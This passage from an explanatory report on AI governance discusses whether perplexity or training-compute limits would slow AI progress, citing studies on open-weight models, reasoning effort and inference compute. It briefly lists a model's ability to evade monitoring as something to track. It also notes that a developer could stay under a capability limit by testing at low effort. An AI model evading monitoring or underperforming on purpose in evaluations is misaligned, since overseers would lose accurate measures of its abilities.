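In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue despite such a limit. Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and adjusted their perplexities for differences in tokenizers. At a given perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points per year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points per year for the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov infers that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.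 The slowdown could well be smaller, because developers would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

These comparisons mix the effects of better training and longer reasoning. Running one model at several effort levels shows the effect of inference-time computation more clearly. Du and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 scored 26% without reasoning and 90% at the highest effort. Its pretraining perplexity is the same in both cases, so the two settings would count as equally capable under a perplexity limit.

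Limits on training computation don't account for computation used at inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. In an analysis it published in August 2026, models needed 1.6 million tokens to match the GPQA Diamond score that models trained with ten times as much computation reached with 111,300. The analysis calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts give a factor of about 14. Either way, someone could partly make up for a limit on training by using more computation at inference, although models with more training scored higher at every token budget.

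Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit as one part of a wider agreement, even though they think further training of existing models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on overall capability would need to specify the token budget for the test, or a developer could stay under the limit by testing the model at low effort.
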